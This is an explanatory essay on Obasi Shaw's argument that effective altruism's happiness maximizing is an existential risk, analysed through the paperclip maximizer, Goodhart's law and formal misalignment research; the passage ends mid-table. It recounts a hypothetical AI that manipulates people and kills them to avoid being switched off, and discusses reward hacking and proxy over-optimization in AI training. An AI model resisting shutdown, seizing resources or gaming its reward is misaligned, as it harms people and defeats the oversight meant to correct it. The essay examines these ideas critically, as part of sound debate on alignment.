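# Obasi Shaw's Argument That Effective Altruism's Happiness Maximizing Is an Existential Risk

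## What does Shaw argue, and why was the essay written?

On 30 August 2022, Obasi Shaw posted the essay "The Happiness Maximizer: Why EA is an x-risk" on the Effective Altruism Forum, the effective altruism movement's main online discussion board. Shaw argues that a movement trying to produce as much happiness as possible shares a flaw with the runaway artificial intelligence (AI) that many of its members fear, because either one, with enough power, would remake the world into something that almost nobody else wants. Shaw thinks the movement does a lot of good now but will stay safe only as long as it stays weak or divided.

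### The ideas behind the essay

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do as much good as possible. Shaw works from the definition on the movement's website, which describes a philosophy and community "focused on maximizing the good you can do" through career, projects and donations. Shaw first heard of EA years before writing the essay, through organizations like GiveWell, which looks for the charities that improve the most lives per dollar. These tended to be charities that hand out malaria medicine and mosquito nets.

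Much of the thinking in effective altruism draws on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing, counting everyone equally. Shaw treats the movement and the theory as nearly the same thing and calls effective altruists "the true utilitarians". But a person can take part in effective altruism without being a utilitarian. One judge of the contest Shaw entered said they held non-consequentialist views, which rule out utilitarianism, and called them a minority position in the movement.

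By 2022 much of the movement had shifted its focus from causes like mosquito nets to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that if future people count as much as living ones, and there could be vastly more of them, then threats to their existence outweigh almost any present problem. The philosopher Brian Berkey says in an article in the student magazine 34th Street (2026) that, on this view, global poverty becomes "a rounding error" next to human extinction. Longtermism was also in the news when Shaw was writing. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, announced on the EA Forum on 16 August 2022 that *What We Owe the Future*, his book-length case for longtermism, was out that day. Shaw's essay followed two weeks later.

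An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it in a March 2022 talk as the risk of an event that could "destroy the entire future" and everything the human species might still do. Alice Crary (2023), a philosopher and critic of longtermism, credits the term to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to Crary, longtermists think the most probable existential risks are engineered pathogens and AI that does not share liberal values. Shaw argues that effective altruism's happiness maximizing is also an existential risk.

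### The paperclip maximizer

Bostrom also came up with the paperclip maximizer, the thought experiment on which the whole essay depends. A maximizer is an agent that always picks whatever yields the most of one thing, no matter what happens to other things. The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary superintelligent AI of this kind, and Shaw retells its story as follows.

A wealthy paperclip manufacturer builds the first AI that is far more capable than any human and gives it the dull job of making paperclips. At first it invents cheaper ways to make them, and its owner is delighted. Then it studies human psychology, because people are a useful workforce, and learns how to get them to do what it wants. Soon people all over the world are building automated paperclip factories for it. In the end it kills everyone, because living humans might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and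 because their bodies contain material it can use.

The AI in this story takes each step because it helps with the job, not out of malice or because of a malfunction. AI researchers call the general pattern instrumental convergence. Agents with quite different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as getting resources and avoiding being switched off, because these help with nearly anything. For example, an AI whose only goal is to solve a very hard mathematical problem might try to turn the whole Earth into computing equipment.

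Shaw explains the mechanism through the utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score, which an agent then tries to maximize. The paperclip AI's rule counts only paperclips, so human deaths don't lower its score. Shaw sees the same design in utilitarianism, which also tries to maximize a single measure. He thinks an AI maximizing folded laundry, corporate profit or funny videos would be just as dangerous, and so would one maximizing world peace, because a world without people would have no conflict. In AI safety terms, all of these machines are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from what the people affected want or value.

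Writers on AI safety doubt that happiness would be a safer goal. In *Happiness maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls an early proposal to train an AI to recognize pictures of smiling faces and treat them as its reward, in the hope that it would come to value happiness. Yudkowsky expects a lot to go wrong with any such plan, and describes how the proposed goal tends to shift during discussion from smiles to pleasure, then to happiness, then to "true happiness". Shaw applies this worry to effective altruism, a movement of people rather than a machine.

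### The contest and Shaw's motives

The essay was an entry in a contest that the effective altruism movement ran for criticism of itself. On 1 June 2022, in *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) invited critical work on the movement's ideas, organizations and habits, with a deadline of 1 September. They welcomed entries from people with no connection to the movement. They offered $100,000 in prizes of $20,000, $5,000 and $1,000, and said they might award a further $100,000 for a piece likely to change the movement's course significantly. The money came from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried.

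Vaintrob and colleagues gave several reasons for paying people to criticize them. One was that a company that does its job badly loses money and eventually fails, whereas a charity can keep raising funds whether or not it achieves much, so someone has to check its results. They also quoted MacAskill's fear that the movement could turn into a club in which people must hold certain beliefs to get funding. Judges would ask how much an entry had changed their minds about something important. Other things being equal, they preferred entries that dealt with a few arguments and recommended a specific, realistic change.

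Shaw's essay does not fit that description very well. It is about 8,000 words long and criticizes the movement as a whole. It ends with recommendations, but Shaw calls the practical ones "off-hand suggestions" and claims more confidence about the problem than about the solution. Shaw reports never having come across the claim that effective altruism is itself a form of AI, but the central comparison was not entirely new to the contest. The EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* (2022) page lists an entry from 19 June by a user called turchin. Its title likens effective altruism to the AI alignment problem, the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people want them to have.

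The organizers received 341 submissions and announced the results on 1 October 2022. They gave $120,000 to 31 entries: $65,000 for the top prizes, $5,000 each for seven runners-up and $1,000 each for twenty honorable mentions. The top prizes went to a pair of posts on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, a review of a well-known forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, and a new framework for population ethics. Shaw's essay is not among the published winners. It is unknown whether it was one of the roughly 60 finalists, because the organizers never released that list. They had not vetted the entries enough to want to promote them. One panelist's guess about the entries as a whole may be relevant to Shaw's: the more a piece attacked the movement's foundations, the less likely it was to offer crisp recommendations, since doing either takes a lot of work.

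Karnofsky (2022), writing from inside the movement, made a similar case in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, which he published outside the competition the day after its deadline.

After some months of reading about effective altruism and discussing it with friends, Shaw noticed that nearly all of them called themselves "EA-adjacent" when asked whether they were effective altruists. They had read the main texts and agreed with most of them, but felt uncomfortable and couldn't say why. Shaw had given the same answer and felt bad about it, because a person who accepts the ideas ought either to join in or to be able to explain why not. Shaw would like to say that this moral discomfort prompted the essay, but admits that the $20,000 prize may have had more to do with it.

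Shaw suspects that the friends' unease is a sound intuition they have not managed to put into words, and tries to do that for them in the essay. Shaw explains the louder public criticism of 2022 in a similar way. Critics complain about how the movement spends its fast-growing funds, but Shaw thinks their underlying fear is of its conviction.

### The argument step by step

Shaw sums up the case in three points: effective altruism is a rogue AI, its members serve that AI without knowing it, and the only way out from the inside is to give up maximizing the good. The full argument has seven steps, though Shaw does not number them.

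1. **Effective altruists follow through on a utilitarianism that most people hold loosely.** Most people, Shaw believes, would like to do as much good as they can, and give up when the sums get hard or the answer looks extreme. Someone wondering whether to buy a used petrol car, borrow for an electric one or pay more rent to live within cycling distance of work soon settles for whatever seems good enough. Effective altruists do the sums and then accept the result, even when it leads them from mosquito nets to rogue AI, unborn generations and the happiness of animals.

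2. **The movement equates the good with world happiness.** Philosophers have never agreed on what the good is. The movement, according to Shaw, has made a broad decision to treat it as happiness, which makes happiness its maximand, the thing a maximizer tries to get the most of. Shaw puts the reasons for that decision "beyond the scope of this article".

3. **Any powerful maximizer with an inexact goal produces a dystopia.** This is the lesson Shaw draws from the paperclips. A small error in the goal hardly shows at first, as with an arrow that leaves the bow slightly off line, and it matters more the further the maximizer gets.

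4. **No measure of happiness can match human interests exactly.** People want different and incompatible things. They also value some things that nobody can measure, and Shaw calls it a "measurement trap" to credit only what one can measure and so neglect or destroy the rest.

5. **The movement acts as an emergent AI.** Its members reward ideas that seem to increase happiness and drop those that do not, and Shaw thinks that together they amount to a single maximizer which none of them designed.

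6. **It is harmless only because it is weak.** Shaw praises the movement's humanitarian work warmly, and says that it turns out well because the movement is in a "sweet spot", strong enough to help and too weak to do great harm.

7. **It must therefore disband, limit its power or diversify its goals.** Shaw expects nothing from the first of these remedies and little from the second, and so recommends the third.

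### Two conditions for disaster

Shaw connects these steps with a test taken from the paperclip story. A maximizer causes a catastrophe if its idea of what is good does not align perfectly with human interests, and if it is capable enough both to create a dystopia and to overcome the people who try to stop it. The paperclip AI meets the first condition because its only goal is to make paperclips, and the second because it can outwit everyone.

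The argument needs both conditions, and Shaw expects critics to attack one or the other. If the movement's goal matched human interests exactly, more power would bring the world closer to a real utopia. If the goal is wrong but the movement cannot overcome resistance, then, as Shaw imagines a defender saying, effective altruists are at best a group of great philanthropists and at worst "mostly harmless". Shaw accepts the logic of this reply. Even a paperclip maximizer would do no damage, and might be slightly useful, if it could never run more than a few factories.

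Shaw also accepts that in 2022 the movement did not meet the second condition. "EA is an x-risk" is therefore a claim about where the movement is heading, and it depends on the premise that the movement's power will keep growing. Shaw expects this growth because people who want to do the most good cannot be content with doing a little and have a duty to seek the power to do more. Shaw also thought that the movement's power had grown alarmingly fast over the previous two years or so.

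Shaw thinks the first condition already holds and always will. The standard is very strict, because any error in the goal counts as misalignment. Shaw also uses "dystopia" broadly, to include both a world without humans and a world that is only slightly wrong in the eyes of everybody whose values differ a little from those of the people who built it. Only the worst of these outcomes would be existential catastrophes in the usual sense of extinction or permanent ruin. To justify the title, Shaw has to show that a small error in the goal can lead a maximizer to cause one of them.

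## Does a slightly wrong goal become disastrous when pursued to the limit?

Shaw relies on the image of an arrow that leaves the bow slightly off line to argue that a small error is enough to cause disaster. The arrow seems to be heading for the bullseye for most of its flight, and people can see that it was always going to miss only when it lands somewhere else.

Shaw then imagines two rivals to the paperclip maximizer. The first makes binder clips. To a human, the two machines have nearly the same goal, a world full of small devices for holding paper together, but by the paperclip maximizer's standard a world of binder clips is worthless. The second rival makes only blue paperclips. These all count as paperclips, but the two machines still conflict because blue dye takes up factory space that could be used to make more paperclips. Shaw sees effective altruists in the same position, because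 a committed longtermist has to begrudge the money that goes to mosquito nets and a committed supporter of nets has to resist the money that goes to AI risk.

The essay also imagines what some of these people would do if they won. In one scenario, longtermists run a eugenics program that allows only the births of people whose genes make them likely to be happy. In another, anti-abortion effective altruists persuade governments that creating a new happy person is the most good anyone can do, and contraception bans spread around the world. Both groups are maximizing happiness, but with opposite policies on births. Shaw grants that some readers may not find every scenario dystopian, and says this is the point.

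Shaw conflates two claims here. The first is that people disagree about what is good, so whatever a maximizer builds will look wrong to somebody. The second is that any single goal leaves out something that even the people who chose that goal value.

The claim about disagreement is true, but it doesn't support Shaw's conclusion as strongly as he wants. The clip makers have no common ground because each cares about only one thing, whereas people care about many things and share some of them. Someone who gives animals a little more weight than a neighbor does might still much prefer the neighbor's ideal world to the present one. Disagreement does raise the question of who gets to decide for everyone, but a world imposed unfairly isn't necessarily a catastrophe. The claim about omission raises a more serious danger.

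### A worked example

Suppose a society has 100 units of resources to divide between happiness, which it can measure, and another good that it can't measure, such as freedom. Call the two amounts h and m. A maximizer that counts only happiness will keep moving resources from m to h until m is zero. How bad the result is depends on how the two goods combine, and the table shows two possibilities.

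| h | m | True value if it is √h + √m | True value if it is √(h × m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 50 |
| 55 | 45 | 14.1 | 49.75 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If true value is √h + √m, one good can partly make up for the loss of the other. The maximizer finishes with a value of 10, about 29% below the best possible result, which is a serious loss but not a total one. If true value is √(h × m), each good is worthless without the other, and the maximizer destroys all value. Both cases fit the arrow analogy at first, because moving from 20 to 50 units of happiness is an improvement, and a society that looked only at the early results would be pleased with its maximizer.

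The row with 55 and 45 shows a different mistake, in which the maximizer counts both goods but gives happiness slightly too much weight. Suppose true value is √(h × m), but the maximizer instead maximizes h to the power 0.55 times m to the power 0.45. It settles at 55 and 45, where true value is 49.75 instead of 50, a loss of half a percent. Further optimization doesn't increase the error, because this split already maximizes the slightly wrong goal. So leaving out an essential good can be ruinous, but slightly misjudging its importance may lose almost no value. This is weaker than Shaw's claim that any inexact goal ends in dystopia.

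A small error in the weights can still be ruinous if the maximizer also treats the goods as interchangeable, which helps Shaw's argument. Suppose it has 100 units to spend and maximizes 0.55h + 0.45m. An even split scores 50 and spending everything on happiness scores 55, so it spends everything on happiness. A weight of 0.51 on happiness would have the same effect. The formula therefore has to include the right goods and also reflect that people want some of each.

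In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) ran a test much like this example. They asked two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to harvest two goods under a cap on the total per step. Each good brought diminishing rewards, so the sensible policy was to balance them. Each model did ten trials of 100 steps. Both frequently began well and then drifted into harvesting one good and ignoring the other. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku was harvesting only the first good by the eleventh step, and it finished with 1,076 units of that good and 154 of the second. An explicit hint to balance the goods helped a lot but didn't eliminate the failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, among other explanations, that developers train models on weighted sums like the one above, but they did not test this, and both models are now old. The models also knew about both goods, so this was not a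 case of omission.

A different formula, such as √(h × m), would offer some protection. Its score falls toward zero as any one good does, so the maximizer gains nothing by sacrificing one good entirely. But Shaw is worried about goods that nobody thought to include, and the formula wouldn't protect those.

### Goodhart's law and the formal results

Economists and AI researchers call the general problem Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people optimize for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this happens in AI training. Developers can't write down exactly what they want, so they train a model to score well on a proxy, a stand-in measure built from human ratings or automatic checks. At first, answers that score well really are better. But strong optimization pushes the model towards kinds of answers that the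 proxy's makers had few examples of, and the scores for those answers mostly reflect superficial signs of quality.

Not every error in a proxy has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that equals the true value plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the options are still ranked correctly, so no amount of optimization does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results for less trivial errors, where the effect of optimization depends on why the highest-scoring options score so well. Optimizing the proxy stays useful if those options are mostly there because they are extremely good, but if they are mostly there because the proxy is extremely wrong about them, further optimization becomes useless and, in the worst case, harmful. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment on legal reasoning in which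 the extra optimization was useless but not harmful. Over the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02, while the true reward stayed flat and averaged 0.03.

The best-known formal argument for collapse concerns goals that leave out things people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that a person values and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but resources are limited, so the robot can't raise them all at once. Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly to raise one in its goal and score better, so it would not have settled.

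That need not be a disaster, as the first column of true values in the table shows. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Roughly, any sufficiently extreme change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and the missing attribute must be able to fall far enough to do real damage. Then optimizing *any* fixed, incomplete goal eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off. One way to satisfy the first condition is diminishing returns, where each attribute matters less as it becomes more plentiful.

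Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's wellbeing. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and wellbeing is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the goal. As the system pursues this goal, overall value rises, levels off and then drops. The same happens if the goal includes any other two of the four. This strongly supports Shaw's point about omitted goods, but it doesn't apply to a goal that includes everything and gets the weights slightly wrong.

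Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to Shaw's full claim. They study an agent that judges outcomes only, by a fixed goal, and they ask how much information about people's true preferences the goal must contain for the agent to be safe. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between two baselines. The higher one is what an agent achieves by acting blindly, and the lower one is what a very capable agent achieves by maximizing an arbitrary goal. An untrained robot, for example, will probably just fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the whole world. Their main theorem has this form:

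information needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, and D grows as the arbitrary-goal baseline gets worse relative to the safety threshold. Since any particular detailed future is very unlikely to be attainable, p is tiny and the requirement is enormous. For an agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. If they are right, every goal anyone could actually write down is very wrong, so Shaw's "slightly wrong" goal hardly ever occurs.

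They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which is a counterpart to Shaw's sweet spot. However little information a goal can contain, some goal within that limit will do better than acting blindly if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

The theorem depends on the strong assumption that an agent can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other. Human values don't fit this assumption, because if a world with healthy, free and happy people is good, a world with slightly fewer of them is probably good too. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement is likely to stay huge. But they still assume that an agent can't use what it learns about one group to judge another, and a nearly correct theory of the good would be useful because it applies to new cases.

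In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much a better proxy helps. They used a large AI judge with 70 billion parameters to stand in for people's true preferences. The judge compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained much smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then took 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each, had a small model select the answer it rated highest from larger and larger samples of these, and used the large judge to evaluate its selections.

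Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest true gain that a proxy could deliver grew very slowly, roughly with √(log M). If the gain were proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by about 40%. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the results, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for a straight line. They conclude that the amount of optimization should depend on the amount of data behind the proxy, to avoid over-optimizing. This fits Shaw's advice to keep a maximizer weak while its goal is poor, but it does not show that exceeding the limit is catastrophic, since the worst that can happen in this experiment is a bad answer.

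### How small is the target?

Whether a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster also depends on how quickly value falls as the goal moves away from the ideal one. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of a paper by the research organization Forethought, compares reaching a near-ideal future to sailing to an uninhabited island. On the "easy eutopia" view, the island is large, and a society could reach it without aiming at any precise idea of the good. Forethought's researchers think the island is small. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Better Futures* that his own view is close to expecting that, if humanity survives this century, its future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one.

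This supports Shaw's argument less than it seems to, because a future can fall far short of the best one without being disastrous. A commenter in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still be far better than the world today. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy, free people living at peace on a restored Earth. Such a world would not be a dystopia even if it fell very far short of the best possible future, as it might if value keeps rising with the resources that people put to the best possible use. If value has an upper limit, the same world might already be close to it.

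The same paper argues against the idea that the future is almost certain to be either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. A permanent dictator, for example, could produce anything from a terrible society to a wonderful one, depending on what the dictator wanted. But one of the paper's examples supports a milder version of Shaw's worry. Suppose a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction this century, but would also make civilization permanently 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and locking in authoritarian control. The government would do more harm than good, because it would give up 5% of the future's value to avoid a 1% chance of losing all of it. So a modest but permanent flaw can matter more than a small risk of extinction, even though the flaw is not itself an existential catastrophe.

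The arrow image is also misleading because nobody can steer an arrow after it leaves the bow. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers kept working towards that target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly find that, in their model, each step can be a guaranteed improvement if a person can regularly revise the robot's goal and the robot is slow enough and doesn't waste resources.

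Shaw anticipates this reply. The movement constantly debates and refines its ideas, but it also constantly acts on them, and with growing power. Shaw compares it to an archer who is still learning to aim while each arrow flies further than the last. The movement might do irreversible damage before its ideas are good enough. That is a fair concern, but disaster then depends on how fast the movement learns compared with how fast its power grows, and no longer follows from the error alone.

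### The measurement trap

Shaw thinks the movement will lose that race in any case because of the measurement trap: part of the target can't be observed. For example, a business tracks the screen time and eye movements of people working from home and fires those who don't seem focused. A dating app matches people by their shared interests. Both have some success but miss whatever part of productivity or love they can't detect. Shaw believes that effective altruists equate the good with happiness because happiness can be observed and roughly measured, and that they risk destroying whatever can't be observed or measured.

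But pursuing happiness without measuring friendship will destroy friendship only if there is some easier way to make people happy, and for most of history there hasn't been. While the two go together, someone who cares only about happiness has good reason to protect friendship as well. The trap becomes dangerous when a maximizer is powerful enough to separate happiness from the things that normally cause it. Even then, a maximizer can safeguard a thing without measuring it. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute as it found it does no harm by pursuing an incomplete goal, although they admit that this would be hard to arrange in practice.

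Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* begins with that kind of separation. The futurist Greg Stock had predicted that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be much more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible and resolved never to take them. He held that a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone enjoys it. He also thought that a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a locked room, with nobody to see them, would have no value. This view is much closer to √(h × m) than to √h + √m.

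Some commenters replied that people must value discovery because it makes them happy. The essay already answers this. Someone who takes a painkiller while writing a blog post ends up in less pain, but that need not be the only or main reason for taking it. Similarly, happiness can result from nearly everything people do without being their only reason for doing it.

### The altruist who stops feeling

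Shaw makes the point with a longer story, adapted from an unpublished one by a friend, Iris Chung. An ordinary effective altruist has a brain tumor that isn't immediately deadly but gradually removes all feeling. The patient loses joy and anger, then attachment to other people, and then knows only as a fact that severe pain differs from mild pain. Colors fade to gray. Meanwhile, hard choices become easy. The patient goes vegan, gives up Netflix and restaurants, and buys a few hundred mosquito nets with the savings. The patient also leaves a beloved social work job for a consulting job that pays twice as much, and gives half of the extra salary to charity. When a doctor offers a fairly safe treatment that would reverse the damage, the patient declines it to remain a better altruist.

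Shaw expects most readers to see a tragedy here, although nobody has died or been "measurably harmed". Shaw concludes that people value all of human experience, including sorrow and exhaustion, and that effective altruism has no way to count the loss.

A utilitarian would reply that the loss does count, because utilitarianism gives the patient's joy the same weight as anyone else's. Losing all of it is an enormous harm, which the good done by the nets may or may not outweigh. If it does, the patient has made a terrible sacrifice for a good cause, and a utilitarian can mourn that too. A utilitarian also wouldn't recommend the tumor to everyone, because a world in which nobody felt anything would contain no happiness. The story is therefore a poor test of whether only happiness matters, since happiness is one of the things the patient loses.

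Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a better test. Nozick asks whether you would plug into a machine for life if it could give you any experiences you liked while your body floated in a tank. You would feel as if you were writing a great novel or making a friend, but you would not be doing either. Nozick thinks people have reason to refuse because they want to actually do things and to be a certain kind of person. The tumor leaves the good deeds but takes away the patient's happiness. Because the machine supplies happiness and takes away everything else, lost happiness can't explain why you would still refuse to plug in.

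The only part of Shaw's story that remains persuasive is the reaction to losing bad feelings. If happiness were all that mattered, a tumor that removed only grief and had no side effects would be good to have. Many people would hesitate to accept it, because they want to grieve for those they loved. A utilitarian can accommodate this by defining wellbeing more broadly than happiness, for example as getting what one wants. The story is then an objection to maximizing happiness, but not to utilitarianism in general.

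A defender of happiness can also say that these intuitions are unreliable. People may refuse the machine because they are attached to their present lives, or because they suspect it might break down. This might be a good reply in a debate about what is valuable, but it is less useful against Shaw, whose test is whether a maximizer's goal matches human interests. If people want real friends and real discoveries, and would still want them after hearing the counterarguments, then a machine or a movement that gave them only the feeling of having them would be misaligned with them, even if they were wrong to want more.

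## Could a movement that maximizes happiness threaten humanity?

The paperclip AI is dangerous because it can plan and act on its plans. A bad goal does far less harm in an agent that can't do this, so Shaw has to show that effective altruism can pursue its goal in a similar way.

### Is the movement an agent?

As evidence, Shaw describes how members post proposals on the EA Forum, other members attack or refine them, and the ones that seem likely to increase happiness win support. Shaw compares this to an AI whose reward signal strengthens some behavior and weakens the rest. Shaw adds that many people already see corporations, or capitalism, as a form of AI that emerged from human organization, and recommends Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" more highly than anything else on the subject.

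In one of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm saves money by switching off its waste filter, whatever the others do, but once they have all done so, the water is so dirty that every farm earns less than before. This supports one of Shaw's points, that a group can produce a result none of its members want. But the farms ruin the lake because each looks after itself and they have no common goal. Shaw fears nearly the opposite problem, a group that is too good at pursuing one goal together.

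A corporation is closer to a maximizer than effective altruism is. It has managers, can dismiss staff and measures success by profit, so it can stick to a plan that many of its employees dislike. Effective altruism has funders who can refuse a grant, but nobody who can order its members to run a eugenics program. Members who find a conclusion monstrous can argue, leave or call the police. This doesn't rule out atrocities, which states full of ordinary people with mixed values have committed, but those states could punish people who refused to take part.

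Shaw also says that the people an AI of this kind emerges from have the hardest time seeing it, and suggests that effective altruism has already tricked many of those who most fear AI into serving it. But members also wouldn't see such an AI if it didn't exist, so the fact that they don't see one isn't evidence for Shaw's view.

Shaw describes AI as doing nothing but chasing the highest reward, which is too simple for today's language models. Developers use rewards to change a model during training, but the finished model doesn't necessarily act to maximize reward. Its goals depend on which habits the training happened to strengthen.

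The forum may be similar. Its readers can't observe how much happiness an idea will produce, so they reward ideas that persuade them. If this process maximizes anything, it maximizes persuasiveness to effective altruists, which leads to more happiness only if their judgment is good.

### Divided or homogeneous?

Shaw describes effective altruists as divided over their goals and says longtermists and supporters of mosquito nets are bound to resist each other, but later calls the movement "strikingly homogeneous in its conception of good". The two descriptions are compatible if members agree that happiness is what matters but disagree about whose happiness to promote and how. Shaw finds no effective altruists who want to promote human dignity or virtue, or who think that doing good means loving one's neighbor.

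But Shaw's own example of the blue paperclips implies that agreement at this level isn't enough. Two maximizers with nearly the same goal still compete for the same factories. The movement so far hasn't agreed on what to do, as it would have to in order to become a single powerful agent.

*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) reports how roughly 1,850 members of the movement rated different causes. AI risk and global health tied for first, and about 70% of respondents rated each a top or near-top priority. Asked to divide the movement's resources, members gave roughly 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to helping animals in the near term. Members split into two camps over longtermism itself.

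Shaw expects debate to make the movement more united, but it became less united around one cause over nine years of debate. In 2015, the earliest of these surveys that Pedersen and Moss discuss, global health was the clear favorite. By 2024, AI risk had caught up with it and animal welfare had joined the leading group. In Shaw's favor, highly engaged members, who probably have the most influence, would give 38.9% of the money to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged. But even they would give most of it to other causes.

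### Does the movement equate good with happiness?

Shaw assumes that the movement has chosen to maximize happiness, but its leading definitions are more cautious. In 2019 William MacAskill defined effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and then acting on the findings. He tentatively took "the good" to mean wellbeing, counted impartially. He also distinguished effective altruism from utilitarianism, because effective altruism doesn't say how much people must sacrifice for others or that good ends justify any means.

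Shaw quotes wording from the movement's website that includes the word "maximizing". A later definition, which Chappell (2023) quotes in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, describes effective altruism as looking for "the best ways of helping others" and then using them. Chappell, a philosopher who defends the movement, still explains this as trying to maximize the return on people's moral effort.

Maximizing the return on a fixed effort is much safer than maximizing without limit. Suppose someone gives away a tenth of their salary and looks for the charity that will save the most lives with it. They are maximizing within a budget, and can spend the rest on their children or on Netflix. The paperclip AI has no such limit, and treats the whole world as material for paperclips. Shaw could reply that the most committed members keep increasing what they commit, until it includes their careers and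 as much political power as they can get. That may be true of some people, but it doesn't follow from the definition of effective altruism.

Members' own beliefs are closer to Shaw's description. According to *Just say no to utilitarianism*, a critical post on the EA Forum, 70% of respondents to the movement's 2019 survey identified with utilitarianism. Rethink Charity ran the survey and received 2,513 responses. The figure is old, and it shows only which of a few labels people preferred, since the survey didn't define them. *Non-utilitarian effective altruism* agrees that utilitarianism "presently encloses" the movement's thinking, and argues that this drives away people who would otherwise join.

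But people can identify with a theory without always following it. *What do staff at CEA believe?* is an informal survey at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organizations. About a third of respondents called themselves "very consequentialist", meaning that they judge acts by their results. Many others reasoned that way when choosing projects but not in daily life, and many were "big fans of moral uncertainty". So Shaw is roughly right about the theory that most members favor, but wrong to treat it as a fixed goal that the movement pursues without limit.

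### How powerful is it?

Shaw's prediction also depends on the movement becoming much more powerful. In August 2022 this looked likely. The movement was receiving large amounts of money, much of it from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose FTX Future Fund was paying for the contest Shaw had entered.

Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, about ten weeks after Shaw posted the essay. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Community Response Survey Results* describes the collapse as a significant disruption to funding for effective altruism and AI safety. Pedersen and Moss say the collapse reduced the movement's activity and available funds after years of consistent growth.

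Shaw worried about what would happen when effective altruists began to run for office. Carrick Flynn had already done so, in a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon in the spring of 2022. Protect Our Future, a political committee that Bankman-Fried financed, spent more than $10 million to support him, and he lost by a wide margin. One defeat doesn't prove that the movement can't win elections, but a group that struggles to win a single primary is far from being able to overcome everyone who resists it.

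The movement's power did not keep growing as Shaw expected. It depended heavily on one donor and shrank when that donor failed. The movement could become rich again, though, and money is only one form of power.

### Could a utilitarian want humanity to end?

If the movement became powerful enough, its goal could threaten human survival in two ways. A happiness maximizer might decide that other beings could use the world's resources better, or that human life carries too great a risk of misery. In one of Shaw's scenarios of the first kind, some effective altruists start a nuclear war to kill all humans because they calculate that the cockroaches living on Earth over the next 1.5 billion years would outnumber all the people who could ever live.

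The philosopher Richard Pettigrew examines the second possibility in detail in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), which compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of human extinction in the next century by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount, painlessly. Either way, the chances of all other possible futures change in proportion.

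Pettigrew measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life. A long, happy future has a population of 10 billion for a billion years, so it is worth 10¹⁹. A long, miserable future is worth −10¹⁹. The first three columns of the table give Pettigrew's assumptions, and the other two follow from them.

| Future | Value | Chance | Contribution if risk-neutral | Contribution if risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
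| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | +100 trillion | +0.32 trillion |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | +0.1 trillion | +0.1 trillion |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
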